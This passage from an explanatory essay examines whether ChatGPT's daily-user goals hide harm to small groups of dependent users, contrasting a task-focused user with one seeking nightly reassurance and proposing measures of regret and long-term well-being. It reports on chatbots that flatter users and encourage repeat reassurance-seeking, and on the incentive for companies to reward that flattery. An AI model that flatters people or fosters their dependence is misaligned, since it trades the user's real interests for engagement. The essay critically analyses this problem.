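However, the study classified messages, not the people who sent them. Paul's question about his heart would count as a request for information or health advice, just as a single sensible question from someone with a new symptom would. To tell the two apart, the software would have to detect that he had asked it every night for a month. The 11% of messages that express something don't identify people like him either, since most of them may be small talk.

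OpenAI can also point to competition. A free user can open Gemini in another tab, and a subscriber can cancel at the end of the month. If Ruth still returns to ChatGPT every morning, she presumably thinks it serves her at least as well as the alternatives. Gemini's rapid growth in 2025 suggests that people do switch, so OpenAI could lose Ruth if ChatGPT stopped serving her well.

Competition is weaker where ChatGPT's memory makes switching harder. It also helps Paul less, because it gives him a choice of chatbots that will reassure him when he would be better off not asking. In the experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, more than half of people preferred a flattering AI after trying several. If that holds more widely, a company whose chatbot flatters less may lose customers to one whose chatbot flatters more. Even with competition, a daily return shows that someone prefers ChatGPT to its rivals,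 not that using it has left them better off.

### How an average hides a small group

OpenAI's October 2025 estimates suggest that people in serious difficulty are a tiny part of its audience. The company estimated that 0.07% of weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, 0.15% showed heightened attachment, and 0.15% expressed suicidal intent, Platformer reported. These groups may overlap.

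The 1.2 million people with heightened attachment barely affect the daily count. Even if all of them came every day, they would make up only 0.26% of the roughly 457 million daily users assumed in the earlier example. If OpenAI helped them all overcome the need to return and they stopped coming, the drop would be easy to miss among the usual changes between weekdays and weekends.

The same is true of average well-being. Suppose that ChatGPT improves most people's lives by 0.1 points on a ten-point scale but makes life worse by 5 points for 0.15% of users. The average change is:

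0.9985 × 0.1 − 0.0015 × 5 ≈ 0.092

The average user is still better off, and the harm to 1.2 million people has reduced the average gain by less than a hundredth of a point. A company has to look at these people separately to detect the harm.

These figures also support OpenAI's side. Raising daily users by 5% would have required about 23 million more people a day. The 1.2 million people with signs of severe attachment could not have supplied that increase, because they were too few and already used ChatGPT often. If OpenAI met its goal, nearly all of the increase came from people without those signs.

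But OpenAI's estimates cover extreme cases, and many users may fall between those and Ruth. In a survey before their trial, Kirk and colleagues found that 4% of participants used AI every day for companionship, social interaction or emotional support, mostly through general chatbots such as ChatGPT. Many of them may benefit from it. But that share is far larger than OpenAI's 0.15%, and a warmer or more flattering model could affect how often these people return without making any of them ill. The weekly estimates also undercount the people affected over a year if different users have problems in different weeks.

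### Measures that could tell Ruth from Paul

OpenAI says its main measure is whether people leave having done what they came for, and it could ask a sample of them. Ruth would say yes because her orders were done, but Paul might also say yes because he wanted reassurance and got it. The company would learn more if it also checked whether someone keeps bringing back the same problem, as Paul does, or asks new questions, as Ruth does when her orders change. OpenAI has already used software to follow emotional cues in people's conversations over time without anyone reading them, so it could probably look for repeated questions the same way.

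The company could also measure regret by asking people, a week after a conversation, whether they were glad to have had it. Paul, who wants to stop, might well say no. Researchers already ask similar questions. In *Tailored to you*, a Google DeepMind study, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had 992 people discuss relationships with an AI on five consecutive days and asked whether they regretted what they had disclosed.

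Measuring regret would not identify everyone harmed, though. Someone who leaves a flattering conversation surer of being right in a quarrel has no reason to regret the conversation, even if they then lose a friend over the quarrel. Akbulut and colleagues also found that people's sense of how useful an AI was and how close they felt to it changed mainly with repeated exposure, whether or not the AI was personalized. If satisfaction rises among people who have used ChatGPT for longer, familiarity may be the reason, so a company would need to compare groups that had used different versions for the same length of time.

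The third measure, well-being over months, comes closest to what OpenAI means by helping people thrive, but it is also the hardest to collect. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) reports a survey of 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service for talking to invented characters. About a year later, only 439 answered again, and 108 of those had stopped using chatbots. Sustained companionship with an AI predicted lower well-being, through less contact with other people. The researchers corrected statistically for the missing answers, but with 63% of the original group gone, the results depend heavily on that correction. They also didn't assign anyone to use a companion, so the study, like the figures on heavy use of ChatGPT, can't establish whether the use caused the lower well-being.

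*Long-term Measurements* (2026) reviews the trade-offs among such methods. Controlled trials are best at establishing causes but typically last only weeks. Field studies capture natural behavior on a large scale but give researchers less control. Researchers can use simulated users to study periods too long to observe directly.

OpenAI is in an unusually good position to combine the first two, because it already runs A/B tests on real users. It could invite people to join a six-month comparison and ask about their lives at the start and the end. Phang and colleagues argue that people should know about experiments on their emotional well-being and choose to take part, which would limit the comparison to volunteers. Randomly assigning those volunteers to different versions of ChatGPT would still show which version left them better off.

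OpenAI has published some evidence of this kind. Its experiment with MIT measured well-being directly, although it lasted four weeks and used GPT-4o. In an August 2025 post, OpenAI promised better measurement of long-term usefulness but gave no results. In October 2025, it reported that an updated GPT-5 gave acceptable answers in 97% of the company's test cases on emotional reliance, up from 50%, according to Windows Central's *OpenAI's staggering mental health crisis revealed*.

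That is a large improvement, but the figure comes from automated tests that grade the model's answers. OpenAI says a related test checks whether the model produces content about unhealthy dependence that its rules forbid. ChatGPT could pass such a test every night by answering Paul truthfully and suggesting that he talk to someone, and he could still return the next evening. OpenAI also wrote that it had trained ChatGPT to guide people toward professional care when appropriate. To learn whether this works, the company would need to know how many people followed the suggestion and whether they still needed to ask ChatGPT the same question three months later.
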